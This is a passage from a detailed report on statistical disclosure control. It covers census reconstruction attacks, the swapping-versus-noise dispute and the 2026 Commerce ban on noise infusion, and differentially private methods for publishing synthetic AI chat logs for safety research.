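Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the 2010 tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records. The Bureau had based an earlier claim of 179 million re-identifications on one of them. Suppose two men in a block are 31 and 34, and one is white and the other Black. If the tables give their ages only as 30 to 34, a reconstruction in which the younger man is white fits as well as one in which he is Black, so an outsider who matches names to records by exact age may give both men the wrong race.

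This is compatible with the Bureau's finding about single solutions. Exact ages within bands, and races in the other 30 percent of blocks, can combine in an enormous number of ways across the country. In every combination, the 97 million people in the settled blocks keep the same sex, age band, race and Hispanic origin. Muralidhar's objection therefore applies to the 179 million figure but not to the 2.3 million figure.

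In *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023), Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer also stress that rebuilding a record is different from finding out whose it is. A rebuilt record has no name on it, and several people may share it. The Bureau did link records to names in its study, and 44 percent of Americans were the only person of their sex and age in their block. The Bureau could check its matches, but Ron Jarmin, then its acting director, wrote that an external attacker had no means of confirming theirs. An outsider can now prove that certain records are in the swapped file, but not that a particular record describes the person whose name they have attached to it.

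Keller and Abowd argue in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality* that it is unrealistic to count confidentiality as compromised only if an attacker can rebuild the whole file. An attacker who can trust just a few of the reconstructed records can harm the people in them.

### Ranking the rebuilt records

Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, proposed a way to judge which reconstructed records to trust. Their program starts with random records and adjusts them until they come close to reproducing the published statistics. They ran it 100 times for each area and ranked the resulting records by how often they appeared, on the theory that records found in more runs are more likely to be real.

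Because the real census records are secret, the researchers tested the attack on artificial records released by the Bureau, covering 50 tracts and 300 blocks. They compared it with guesses based on how common each kind of person was in the country, the state, the county and progressively smaller areas. The hardest comparison used half of an area's own records to guess the other half. The attack beat every guess except this one, which it also beat when it started from the same half instead of from random records. For tracts, with the block left out of each record, the researchers could list half as many records as the tract had distinct ones, and more than 90 percent of those listed matched records in the test data.

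Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* and found that the top-ranked records described the most common kinds of people. If 800 residents share a record, an outsider who reconstructs it has at best a 1 in 800 chance of picking the right resident. About 10 percent of the block records were unique, and these did not appear near the top of the ranking.

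Dick and colleagues replied that having the same record as someone else does not keep its contents private. If two married men of 46 have identical records, anyone who rebuilds the record learns both men's incomes. Sánchez and colleagues answered that the attack also generates false records with different incomes, so an outsider wouldn't know which to believe. They counted between 4 and 48 times as many kinds of false record as real ones. But that count seems to pool all 100 runs, and the ranking is meant to place rarely rebuilt records lower. Their point about unique people is more damaging. For those people, the Bureau's proof that some blocks have only one solution is much better evidence of risk than the ranking.

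### Swapping and noise

For the 2010 tables, the Bureau mainly swapped households that stood out in their block, and it swapped more of them in small blocks. To compare this with other methods, Abowd and colleagues protected the 2010 data in several ways and attacked each version. These are the results for the same 3.4 million people and an attacker with the perfect file.

| Protection | People linked | Links correct | Share correct |
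|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as in 2010 | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
| 5% of households swapped | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
| 50% of households swapped | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
| Noise as in the 2020 census | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 21.8% |

Swapping hides the people it moves but does little to protect those it leaves in place. The attacker found no link for 28 percent of this group under the 2010 method, compared with 5 percent in the lighter test, probably because the 2010 method targeted unusual households. Neither test used extra swapping in small blocks, so they don't show how well a heavier version of the 2010 method would have worked. With noise, the attacker did hardly better than someone guessing in proportion to the block's population.

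An earlier test shows why overall match rates couldn't resolve the dispute. The Bureau found that 44.6 percent of rebuilt records matched on all four traits without swapping and 42.7 percent after extreme swapping, which replaced half the households. The Bureau concluded that swapping did not work. Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that most matches had occurred by chance, so swapping made little difference to the rate.

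The alternatives to noise also had drawbacks. Swapping half the households made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. Suppression under the rules of the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7 percent of the block tables that states use to draw voting districts. Before the U.S. Census Bureau made its original plan for 2030, one of its working groups compared ten methods, including three kinds of swapping, and also chose noise.

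These results make a good case for adding noise, but a weaker one for requiring a provable limit. The formal guarantee is very loose at the Bureau's chosen privacy budget, and the evidence that the noise protects people comes from experiments that attacked the data. In June 2026, Desfontaines defended the 2020 decision on similar grounds in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. He calls swapping very unsafe and says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than any other method that stopped the attack. The experiments also don't rule out Ruggles's suggestions of publishing fewer tables or merging tiny blocks.

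The history *It's None of Their Damn Business* finds no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using decennial census data to reveal a particular person's answers. Keller and Abowd reply that a company should fix a known hole in its software before a hacker finds it. The lack of known cases is also limited evidence that the tables are safe, since someone who used them to identify a person would have little reason to announce it.

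### Baselines for conversation logs

An AI lab that publishes only tables could face the same attack. Exact monthly counts of failures by region, occupation and age might let an outsider rebuild a row for each user, though the row would contain only those labels, not the conversation.

When text is released, how much the baseline matters depends on what the attacker is trying to learn. Few people could name the author of an anonymous interview by guessing, so chance explains almost none of Wen and Li's matches. Personal traits are easier to guess. GPT-4 still got many facts about Reddit users right after Staab and colleagues had rewritten the users' comments, but someone who assumed that every user was an American man would also be right fairly often. To measure how much the rewritten text reveals, researchers would need to subtract what the model can guess without reading it.

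Averages can also hide a serious risk. Across the whole population, the 2010 tables looked no more revealing than guessing, but they exposed 2.3 million people about whom guesses would nearly always have been wrong. A lab should therefore report success rates separately for users with unusual jobs, families or problems. To test the risk to the pharmacist, it could give the same release to two groups of readers who know her job, shift and town, but include her conversations for only one group. Readers in both groups might guess that she sleeps badly. If only those who had her conversations could say that she suspects a colleague of tampering with the stock, the release would have exposed her.

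## What noise did to census data, and the 2026 ban

The noise that stopped the reconstruction also produced implausible counts for some blocks. In 2022 Michael Wines of the *New York Times* reported that the 2020 census showed 13 adults and a child living in a downtown Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the Chicago River. The Bureau had warned users to expect such results, including blocks with children but no adults, and had advised them to combine blocks into larger areas before relying on the figures.

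When noise makes census data show people living in a river, the error is easy to spot and does little harm. Data users worried more about errors they could not see in the figures that states use to draw voting districts and demographers use to calculate death rates.

### Voting districts

States build voting districts out of census blocks. US House districts must have almost equal populations, and the Supreme Court once rejected a New Jersey map whose largest and smallest districts differed by less than 1 percent.

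Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested what noise would do to district maps in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*. They used a demonstration file from April 2021, which the Census Bureau had made by running a test version of its new system on the 2010 census. They had a computer draw many possible maps from the noisy counts, then measured the same districts with the original 2010 counts. Districts that looked equal in population in the noisy data could differ by more than courts usually allow.

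The noisy data also undercounted precincts where people of different races, or supporters of different parties, lived together. In a district made up largely of such precincts, these undercounts would add up and make the population seem smaller than it was, whereas purely random errors would mostly cancel out.

Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues (2021) reported more reassuring results in *Census TopDown*, using reconstructed data for Texas. They found that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerable differences in population, and that lawyers could still detect when voters had split along racial lines, a pattern they need to show in many voting rights cases. The disagreement is partly about how equal district populations have to be.

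In response to critics, the Bureau raised its announced budget from 6 in the first demonstration file of October 2019 to 12.2 in the main file of April 2021, and finally to 19.61. The 2021 study therefore shows what an earlier version of the system would have done.

### Death rates above 100 percent

The noise also distorted the death rates that demographers calculate. A death rate is deaths divided by population, and only the population count came from the noisy census. If a county has 20 men over 85 and 4 of them die in a year, the true rate is 20 percent. If noise changes the 20 to 10, the rate doubles to 40 percent, but if noise changes it to 30, the rate falls only to 13 percent. Those two wrong rates average about 27 percent, so even noise that averages to zero makes rates too high on average. If noise changed the 20 to 3, the rate would be an impossible 133 percent.

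Mathew Hauer and Alexis Santos-Lozada (2021) found impossible rates of this kind in *Differential Privacy in the 2020 Census Will Distort COVID-19 Rates*. The distortion was worst for groups of fewer than 1,000 people, which make up 40 percent of the groups formed by dividing counties by age and sex, and 60 percent of those formed by dividing counties by race. In an earlier study, *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States*, Santos-Lozada, Jeffrey Howard and Ashton Verdery (2020) found that differential privacy changed calculated death rates more for Black and Hispanic residents than for white residents, and more in rural counties than in urban ones.

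Demographers estimate a county's net migration, the number of people who moved in minus the number who moved out, by comparing two censuses and allowing for births and deaths. *Differential Privacy and the Accuracy of County-Level Net Migration Estimates* (Richelle Winkler and colleagues, 2022) reports that with the noisy data, the estimates for five-year age groups were accurate enough to use in only about half of counties.

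All of these studies used early demonstration files, which the Bureau released so that users would find such faults, and the studies therefore overstate the errors in the final data. But they are right about which groups the errors affect most, because noise of a given size causes a larger percentage error in a smaller group, and in most counties the smaller groups are minorities and the very old.

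### Other errors in the census

The Bureau's main reply was that the census was never exact. Some people do not answer, others appear twice, and the Bureau has to estimate who lives at addresses where no one responds. In April 2021 it compared its estimates of this uncertainty with the average error from noise in that month's demonstration file.

| | Average error from noise | Estimated uncertainty in the count itself |
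|---|---|---|
| County population | 5 people | 960 people |
| Block population | 3 people | 6 people |

If the two kinds of error are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Noise would then raise the typical error for a block from 6 people to √(6² + 3²), or 6.7, and would make no visible difference for a county. The count also has biases much larger than the effect of noise on national figures. The Bureau's own follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census missed about 5.0 percent of Hispanic residents and 3.3 percent of Black residents, after allowing for people counted twice.

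This is a good answer for total populations, but a weaker one for the demographers, whose complaint was about small groups within a county. It also leaves out that record swapping in 2010 kept the total population of every block unchanged, so users went from no added error in that figure to some.

For race and other characteristics, swapping had added errors too, but nobody outside the Bureau could tell how large they were because the Bureau kept the details secret. Kenny, Cory McCartan and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate them in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods*. The Bureau had by then released a file of noisy counts for 2010, made from the unswapped records and not yet adjusted to remove negative numbers. Anyone could look up the variance of the noise. If *T* is the true count, *S* the swapped count and *σ*² the variance,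 then the squared gap between the noisy count and *S* is, on average,

(*T* − *S*)² + *σ*²

Subtracting *σ*² from the average squared gap leaves the squared error due to swapping. For example, if the squared gap averaged 40 over many blocks and *σ*² was 31, swapping would account for the other 9, a typical error of 3 people.

The team found that the 2020 system was about as accurate as swapping. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other census errors, although they could be relatively large in places with few people. This is strong evidence that noise did not ruin the data, because the same team made the best-known criticism of the 2020 method. The team also found that the unadjusted counts, especially those of Hispanic and multiracial residents, were too noisy for most users to work with directly. An AI lab that left negative values in its tables to avoid the bias from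 removing them would therefore also need to give researchers tools for handling the noise.

### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in the data for voting districts. In June a three-judge panel refused to block the release, and the state dropped the case that September. States then drew their districts from the noisy data.

America First Legal, a law group that Stephen Miller co-founded before he became President Trump's deputy chief of staff, backed a second suit in 2025 to make the Bureau produce new 2020 results, although the state totals contained no noise. According to the latest known report, Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (NPR, June 2026), three judges ruled that the group had sued too late, and it filed again. The new case still challenges a different statistical technique that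 the Bureau used.

By then the critics of noise no longer needed a court.

### The order of 4 June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order with the number DAO 216-26, covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes figures such as gross domestic product. It sets an order of priority:

1. Coarsening is the preferred method for every statistical product.
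2. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product.
3. They may not use noise infusion for any product.

The order cannot override the laws that require the agencies to keep people's answers confidential. If a table would still expose someone after coarsening, the Bureau has to withhold part or all of it.

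The text defines noise infusion as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised on 17 August, states that the ban also includes swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to swapping, the method it used in 2010. A narrower reading might have allowed swapping, because it moves real households around without adding random values.

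The ban applies only to new products that the Bureau itself disseminates. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, it also exempts an artificial version of the Bureau's survey of income and benefits. Outside researchers who write a report using confidential records at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure site for approved projects, may still use other methods, including noise, to protect their results. So may Bureau employees who write a journal article or working paper, if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. An outside economist could therefore publish a figure with noise added, while the Bureau would have to coarsen or withhold the same figure from the same records.

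### Accuracy and trust

The Department justifies the ban by citing accuracy and public confidence. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the Department's products, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples.

Examples do exist, including the people in the river and the undercount of mixed precincts in the April 2021 file. Coarsening has an advantage here. If a table shows that 200 to 250 people live in a village, a planner knows what the office counted and how precisely. A noisy figure of 223 looks exact but may be wrong, and most readers will never look up the variance. An agency that depends on people filling in forms also has reason to avoid publishing figures that look absurd.

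But coarsening also introduces error. If fifty neighbouring rural blocks have four residents each, rounding every count to the nearest ten gives fifty zeros, and the total comes out as 0 instead of 200. If the Bureau instead added random noise with an average size of 3 to each count and kept the negative values, the errors would largely cancel, and the sum would usually be within about 50 of the true total.

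The Bureau could avoid this by rounding and publishing the total for the whole area. This works for counties and towns, whose boundaries the Bureau knows in advance, but not for voting districts, which mapmakers assemble from blocks after the data come out. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, expects coarsening to reduce detail drastically. When NPR asked him whether some political mapmakers might find the results unusable, he replied, "I'm pretty sure most would."

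### Small places

The Association of Public Data Users is most worried about rural areas, tribal areas and neighbourhoods. Its *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be hard to publish. Schools use the number of children of each age to plan, but may get only five- or ten-year age bands. The Bureau may also be less able to publish how many young children it missed in each county, which would make the accuracy of the census harder to check.

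Privacy researchers object that the order also threatens confidentiality. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that many others in the field signed, argues that the order sends the agencies back to techniques from the early 1970s and will result in less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Desfontaines argues that taking away a tool does not remove the trade-off between privacy and detail. If the Bureau wants to publish as many tables as before without noise, it has to accept more risk.

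According to APDU, some critics of the 2020 method also oppose the ban, because they expect communities to lose information. The two positions are consistent, since someone who thought differential privacy damaged small-area data could have hoped for less noise or a return to swapping, and the order rules out both. The ban still allows Ruggles's proposal to merge tiny blocks.

The two sides also disagree about the motive for the order. Dwork and the other signatories attribute it to political interests. At a statistics conference on 2 August, Bureau officials denied that it had political aims, but conceded that they would no longer be able to publish some data they had previously released. One official said that small groups are the hardest to protect and also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance," according to attendees' notes quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau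 Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The demographers had made much the same complaint about noise.

### What has happened since

The Bureau of Economic Analysis was the first to apply the order. On 10 June, it left noise out of its figures on new foreign investment. The Census Bureau has more to change, because it used noise in many of its products.

| Product | The Census Bureau's plan |
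|---|---|
| 2030 census | Release a demonstration product in mid-2027 and ask the public for comments |
| American Community Survey | Change methods gradually and finish by 2029 |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Go back to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Look for alternatives to noise |
| Job and earnings data from state unemployment insurance records | Keep the noise that states require until the agreements with them change |

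The American Community Survey, an annual sample survey of households on subjects such as income, commuting and health insurance, was the first large test. On 4 August the Bureau said it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 one-year figures because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce to ask for a solution. The home builders' and restaurant associations signed the letter, as did civil rights groups and statisticians.

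The figures came out on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with small counts to the same tables from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had removed detail.

That is better than many users had feared, but the one-year figures were never likely to lose the most detail, because they cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few simpler tables. The five-year figures combine more responses and go down to neighbourhoods of a few hundred households, where coarsening would remove far more. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working toward releasing the five-year figures in January 2027. Nobody can say how much detail small places will lose until those figures are released.

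### Choosing a method without its users

The Bureau announced in 2018 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census, more than a year before users could examine a demonstration file. Many users first encountered the new system through a file in which the figures for their own county looked wrong. The Bureau responded to their feedback and more than tripled the privacy-loss budget, but by then users could mostly influence the settings and not the choice of method.

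The Department consulted even less. It took technical advice from the Bureau, but according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the order took effect at once and the public had no opportunity to comment. The Bureau's staff spent years building and defending the 2020 system, and now have to design another. When the demonstration product appears in mid-2027, they will have less than three years before the next census. A new administration could revoke the order before then, and the staff would have to change methods again.

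Better consultation might not have produced agreement. Data users tend to ask for more detail, and the people whose answers are at risk rarely attend the workshops. Still, early tests would have shown users that swapping also introduced errors, which they learned only after the dispute over noise was well under way.

An AI lab could run such tests before it commits to a method. WildChat's conversations are already public, so the lab could try each proposed method on them without exposing anyone further. Safety researchers could repeat their studies on the original and protected versions, and privacy researchers could attack the protected ones. Since few WildChat conversations are long, the lab would also need volunteers to contribute histories as long as the pharmacist's. Researchers who study slow drift could then tell the lab which edits make a history useless to them.

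## Synthetic conversations

A lab could publish artificial conversations instead of editing real ones. In 1993, Donald Rubin suggested that a statistical office keep its real survey records secret, fit a model to them, and publish records drawn at random from the model. The same year, Roderick Little suggested publishing the real records after replacing only the values that were sensitive or could identify someone. Statisticians now call Rubin's version fully synthetic and Little's partially synthetic. *Multiple Imputation for Disclosure Limitation* (Reiter 2009) credits Rubin, Little and Stephen Fienberg with the idea.

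In a partially synthetic health survey, the pharmacist's record might keep her real answers about sleep but list a different town and number of children. Someone could still recognise her from the answers the office did not change. In a fully synthetic survey, no record would be hers. The file would show that night workers sleep badly, but only if the office's model included that link.

Both versions use multiple imputation, a technique that Rubin had developed for filling in answers that people skip. The office draws the artificial values several times to make *m* copies of the file. A researcher runs the same analysis on every copy and averages the results. Let *ū* be the average variance that the copies report, and *b* the variance between their results. The variance of the final estimate is then

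partially synthetic: *ū* + *b*/*m*

fully synthetic: (1 + 1/*m*)*b* − *ū*

Reiter derived the first formula in 2003. The second formula subtracts *ū* because each fully synthetic copy contains newly drawn people, and *b* already includes the error from drawing them. A researcher who treats one copy as real data will be too confident in the result.

### Checking results against the real file

The best-known example is the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The US Census Bureau linked answers from its Survey of Income and Program Participation to tax and benefit records for about 783,000 people. The linked file was too revealing to publish, so the Bureau releases four synthetic copies. Its model synthesises the variables one at a time, predicting each from the earlier ones and then drawing a value at random.

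An earlier version left only sex and the link between spouses unaltered. The U.S. Census Bureau tested it by trying to match the synthetic records to the confidential file, which gave the testers more information than a real intruder would have. The Bureau judged the chance of linking a record to a real person to be negligible.

Researchers can have their results checked. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes the procedure:

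1. A researcher applies for the files, and usually gets approval within five working days.
2. The researcher writes an analysis program and runs it on the synthetic copies until it works without errors.
3. Bureau staff run the same program on the confidential file.
4. They check the output for disclosure and email it to the researcher. This takes at least seven working days, and much longer if the program fails or the samples are too small.

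Statisticians call this validation. A verification server reveals less because it returns only a measure of how close the synthetic result is to the real one. The Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish any results from the synthetic file until the Bureau has validated them.

In *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, Stanley and Totty (2024) ran the same analyses of earnings on the synthetic and original data. The results differed by a median of 8 percent for descriptive figures such as averages, and 24 percent for regressions, which estimate how one thing varies with another. The regressions gave the same sign 79 percent of the time and the same statistical conclusion 63 percent of the time. When the conclusions differed, it was almost always because a real relationship no longer showed up clearly in the synthetic data.

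The causes of these errors would also affect synthetic conversations. Means were less accurate than medians because means depend on extreme values, which synthesis tends to change. Results that tracked people over time were among the least accurate, probably because the Bureau had modelled how much people earned each year but not how their earnings changed. Newer methods do better. Freiman, Totty and Dajani, in *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, report that their prototype preserved 90 percent of statistical conclusions, compared with 94 percent for the Bureau's ordinary public file. They too intend the synthetic data for preparing analyses that the Bureau will then validate.

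An AI lab could copy this arrangement. Outsiders would use synthetic conversations to write and debug a grader that detects endorsed accusations, and the lab would run the grader on its real logs and report the rate of such accusations. The synthetic conversations would only need to be realistic enough to show whether the grader works. But the lab would need staff to run the programs and review the output, and each result it released would reveal a little more about its users.

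### Leaks from synthetic text

*Other applications*, part of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, credits Rubin's proposal with "zero disclosure risk". That claim is too optimistic for a language model, which can memorise passages from its training texts. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data are inherently private a dangerous misconception.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much such data reveal. They trained a language model on film reviews or news articles, had it generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, and gave an attacker only that dataset. Before training, they had inserted a random half of 1,000 test texts, known as canaries, into the training data, 12 times each. The attacker had to work out which canaries were in the training data by checking whether pairs of neighbouring words from each one were unusually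 common in the synthetic text.

The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a text the model was trained on above one it was not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For canaries that resembled the other texts, an attack using only the artificial text scored 0.74 on film reviews and 0.68 on news. An attacker who could query the model itself scored between 0.91 and nearly 1. Publishing only the artificial text therefore reduces the risk considerably but does not remove it.

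The synthetic text contained very little verbatim copying and almost nothing from the strangest canaries. The model had memorised them, but it was unlikely to produce a string of odd words when asked for a film review. The riskiest canaries began like an ordinary review and then became strange. Chat logs often follow the same pattern, with a routine question followed by details that fit only one person.

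The test was deliberately severe, since few texts appear 12 times in a dataset and the attacker could compare the artificial text with the output of models trained on nearly the same data. But the pharmacist returned to the same story for weeks, and a model might learn that story much as it learns a repeated text. An attacker who found out only that her log was in the training data would learn little about her if the data covered all users, but a lot if they covered only users with signs of delusion.

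Differential privacy limits this kind of leak. Researchers have three main ways of generating text that satisfies it.

### Training with noise

The most direct method is to train a language model on the conversations while limiting what it can learn from each. At every training step, software computes how the model's internal numbers should change to predict each example better. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, and adds random noise before updating the model. Every step uses some of the privacy-loss budget. After training, the lab can generate any amount of text with no further privacy loss.

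*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, which used LMSYS-Chat-1M. Yu and colleagues had reason to distrust simple redaction because they had found at least a thousand sensitive passages in about 12,000 user messages from a related public collection, even though its publishers had tried to remove personal information.

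The researchers discarded the chatbots' replies and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 180,000 English user messages. The model then generated a million artificial messages. To bring their mix closer to that of the real messages, the researchers sorted the artificial messages into 1,000 groups by meaning and counted how many real messages were closest to each group. They added noise to these counts and kept artificial messages from each group in proportion to the noisy counts. This step used less than 0.1 of the privacy-loss budget.

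The table shows two tests of the result. MAUVE measures how closely two collections of text match overall, and the best possible score is 1. For the other test, the team trained a smaller model on each set of messages, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Each of these models then replied to 800 real messages, and GPT-4 compared the replies with those of a model trained on FLAN, a public set of language exercises.

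| Training messages | *ε* | MAUVE | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | none | – | 68.9% |
| Synthetic | 5.98 | 0.975 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic | 2.91 | 0.967 | 65.6% |
| FLAN | none | 0.124 | 50% |

The artificial messages were nearly as good as the real ones for teaching a model to follow instructions, but safety researchers have other needs. MAUVE compares the overall mix of messages, so a release could omit every conversation with a one-in-10,000 failure and score about the same. The privacy guarantee covered each message separately, not everything a user wrote. The experiment also left out the replies, which are what most safety researchers want to study. Replies are usually much longer than the messages they answer, and Yu and colleagues suspect that protecting them would reduce accuracy more.

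Results on specialist text are much worse. *SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested four generators on nine sets of medical, legal and financial texts, with *ε* between 0.5 and 4, and found that no generator was best on every set. It trained classifiers on the artificial texts and tested them on real ones. On one set, sentences about cancer research, a classifier trained on real text scored 71.7 out of 100. A classifier trained on artificial text scored 48.2 when the generator was trained without noise, and 11.6 when it was trained with noise at *ε* = 4, hardly better than the 9.1 for always giving the most common answer.

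The chat experiment had large advantages over those on specialist texts. It used 180,000 short messages, while the specialist sets had between 620 and about 10,000 texts, and a given amount of noise does less damage when there are more examples. It also used a larger model and, in its better run, a looser privacy budget. For ordinary chat, a lab with millions of conversations could expect results closer to those of Yu and colleagues, but perhaps not for a rare kind of conversation, of which it might have only a few hundred examples.

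Sun and colleagues also found that an attacker could detect some unusual texts even at tight privacy budgets, occasionally more often than *ε* should allow. One possible reason is that the models' original training data, which the guarantee doesn't cover, already included those texts. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model older than the conversations. A lab that generates text with its latest chatbot might not avoid it, because it may already have trained that chatbot on users' conversations without adding noise.

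### Averaging over many conversations

Another method leaves the model unchanged. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word (or piece of a word) and choosing at random among those with high scores. The lab can show the model *B* real conversations separately, ask it each time to write something similar, and average the *B* sets of scores before choosing each word. If a word scores high for only one conversation, its average score will barely rise.

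Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, made this cheaper. Most of what a score reflects is ordinary grammar and common knowledge, which need no protection. They therefore also compute the scores that the model gives with no private text at all, and limit only the difference that each private text makes, to at most *C* in either direction. One conversation can then shift the average score of any word by no more than *C*/*B*. On the *ρ* scale that the Census Bureau used, each word costs

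*ρ* = ½ × (*C*/(*Bτ*))²

where *τ* sets how random the choice of words is. Suppose *C* and *τ* are both 1 and the text is 500 words long. With 100 conversations the total *ρ* is 0.025, which converts to an *ε* of about 1.2 if *δ* is one in a million. With eight conversations, the model does less than a tenth of the work, but *ε* rises to about 19.

An earlier method needed at least 100 times as much computing as ordinary generation to produce readable text. Vinod and colleagues report producing good text from medical, legal and commercial documents with less than four to eight times the ordinary computing. The privacy guarantee covers one source document, not everything a person wrote, and the privacy loss grows with every word generated. A lab would have to use each conversation only once to keep losses from also adding up across texts. At 100 conversations per text, 100,000 real conversations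 would yield 1,000 artificial ones.

Averaging also makes text bland. Among 100 conversations picked at random, one might be about missing stock and the others about recipes, homework and computer code, and no next word would suit them all. A lab could group similar conversations first, but it might find none like the pharmacist's.

### Voting on candidates

In private evolution, the model that writes the artificial texts never sees the real ones. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted the method from images to text. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes the same loop:

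1. A language model writes a set of random texts.
2. Software represents every text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Each real text votes for the nearest artificial one.
3. The software adds noise to the vote counts and uses them to select which texts survive.
4. The model writes variations on the survivors, and the next round of voting begins.

The votes are the only information that leaves the private data. Each text gets one vote per round, so its influence is easy to limit. But every round uses some of the privacy budget. To protect users, the lab must also cap each user's votes.

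The method needs no training and works with any model that accepts prompts, but it can require thousands of candidates in each of tens of rounds. Sun and colleagues found that it usually did worse than training when neither method used noise, but was often the best of the four once noise was added.

The method can only find what the model already generates. *PrE-Text* (2024) states the method's assumption that a public model has a reasonable chance of producing something similar to the private data. This protects the pharmacist well, because her story can't appear unless the model generates something like it. The closest candidate might be a conversation about a nurse who suspects a colleague of taking medicines. It would get the pharmacist's vote, but the noise would probably hide that vote.

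Some methods apply noise in a way that protects less than it seems to. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) starts from real Reddit posts about financial hardship. A model writes several more abstract versions of each post, software adds noise when choosing one of them, and another model writes variations on the chosen version. The results are realistic, and in the paper's tests an attacker could do no better than chance at detecting which posts had been used. But the noise covers only the choice between versions, so if every version of the pharmacist's message mentions a pharmacist, the chosen one will too. Sun and colleagues left such one-to-one methods out of their comparison because these methods either break the guarantee or need far more noise. It is safer to judge their output as paraphrases of real text.

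### A failure that three users met

All three methods share a limit that follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose that only three users met a certain failure, and that the lab protects everything each user wrote with *ε* = 1. Call the full dataset *D*₃, and remove the three users one at a time to get *D*₂, *D*₁ and *D*₀. Each removal can change the probability of any set of outputs *S* by a factor of at most *e*, so

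Pr[*M*(*D*₃) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e* × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*² × Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*³ × Pr[*M*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*]

and *e*³ is about 20. Let *S* be every possible release that contains an example of the failure. If the generator would have invented such an example with a probability of one in a million, the three real cases can raise this to at most 20 in a million. Methods that use a *δ* allow slightly more, about 6 in a million with the value that Yu and colleagues chose.

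Even if the failure appears in the release, the researcher learns little, because a generator that can write such an example might have made it up. A researcher who initially put the chance that three users had encountered the failure at 0.1 percent could raise that estimate to at most 2 percent.

For *k* users, the factor is at most e^(*kε*). To raise the probability from one in a million to one in two, at least 14 users must have encountered the failure at *ε* = 1, or 132 at *ε* = 0.1. At *ε* = 6, three users could be enough, but the formula gives only an upper limit and doesn't guarantee that increase. In the method of Yu and colleagues, the noise in each group's count was typically about 10 messages, so three extra messages would have been indistinguishable from noise.

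Safety researchers with 100,000 real conversations can expect to catch failures that occur in as few as three of them. A synthetic version with a strict privacy guarantee would lose these failures.

The limit depends on the number of users affected, not on the rate. If a lab with 100 million users drew on all of their conversations, a failure that affects one user in 100,000 would have affected 1,000 people, and the formula would no longer be an obstacle. The remaining obstacles would be the cost of processing so much text and the size of the release, since 100,000 artificial conversations that matched the real proportions would contain about one example. The lab could generate more examples only of failures it already knew about.

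Some researchers want to keep rare texts out of synthetic data. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that differential privacy does not stop a generator from producing something close to one person's unusual message, as long as it would have been almost as likely to do so without that message. The paper's method finds meanings that many users' texts share, adds noise to the average of each such group, and turns the averages back into text. With high probability, its output stays away from any message that has too few others like it. A user would welcome that protection, but it would also deliberately remove the pharmacist's case from the data.

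### The six uses of synthetic logs

The generating model also affects the common cases, because it writes both sides of the conversation. The users it simulates may explain themselves more clearly than real people do, and the simulated chatbot may be more or less agreeable than the one the lab released. Yu and colleagues found that a technical setting, the limit on each example's influence during training, also changed how long the artificial messages were.

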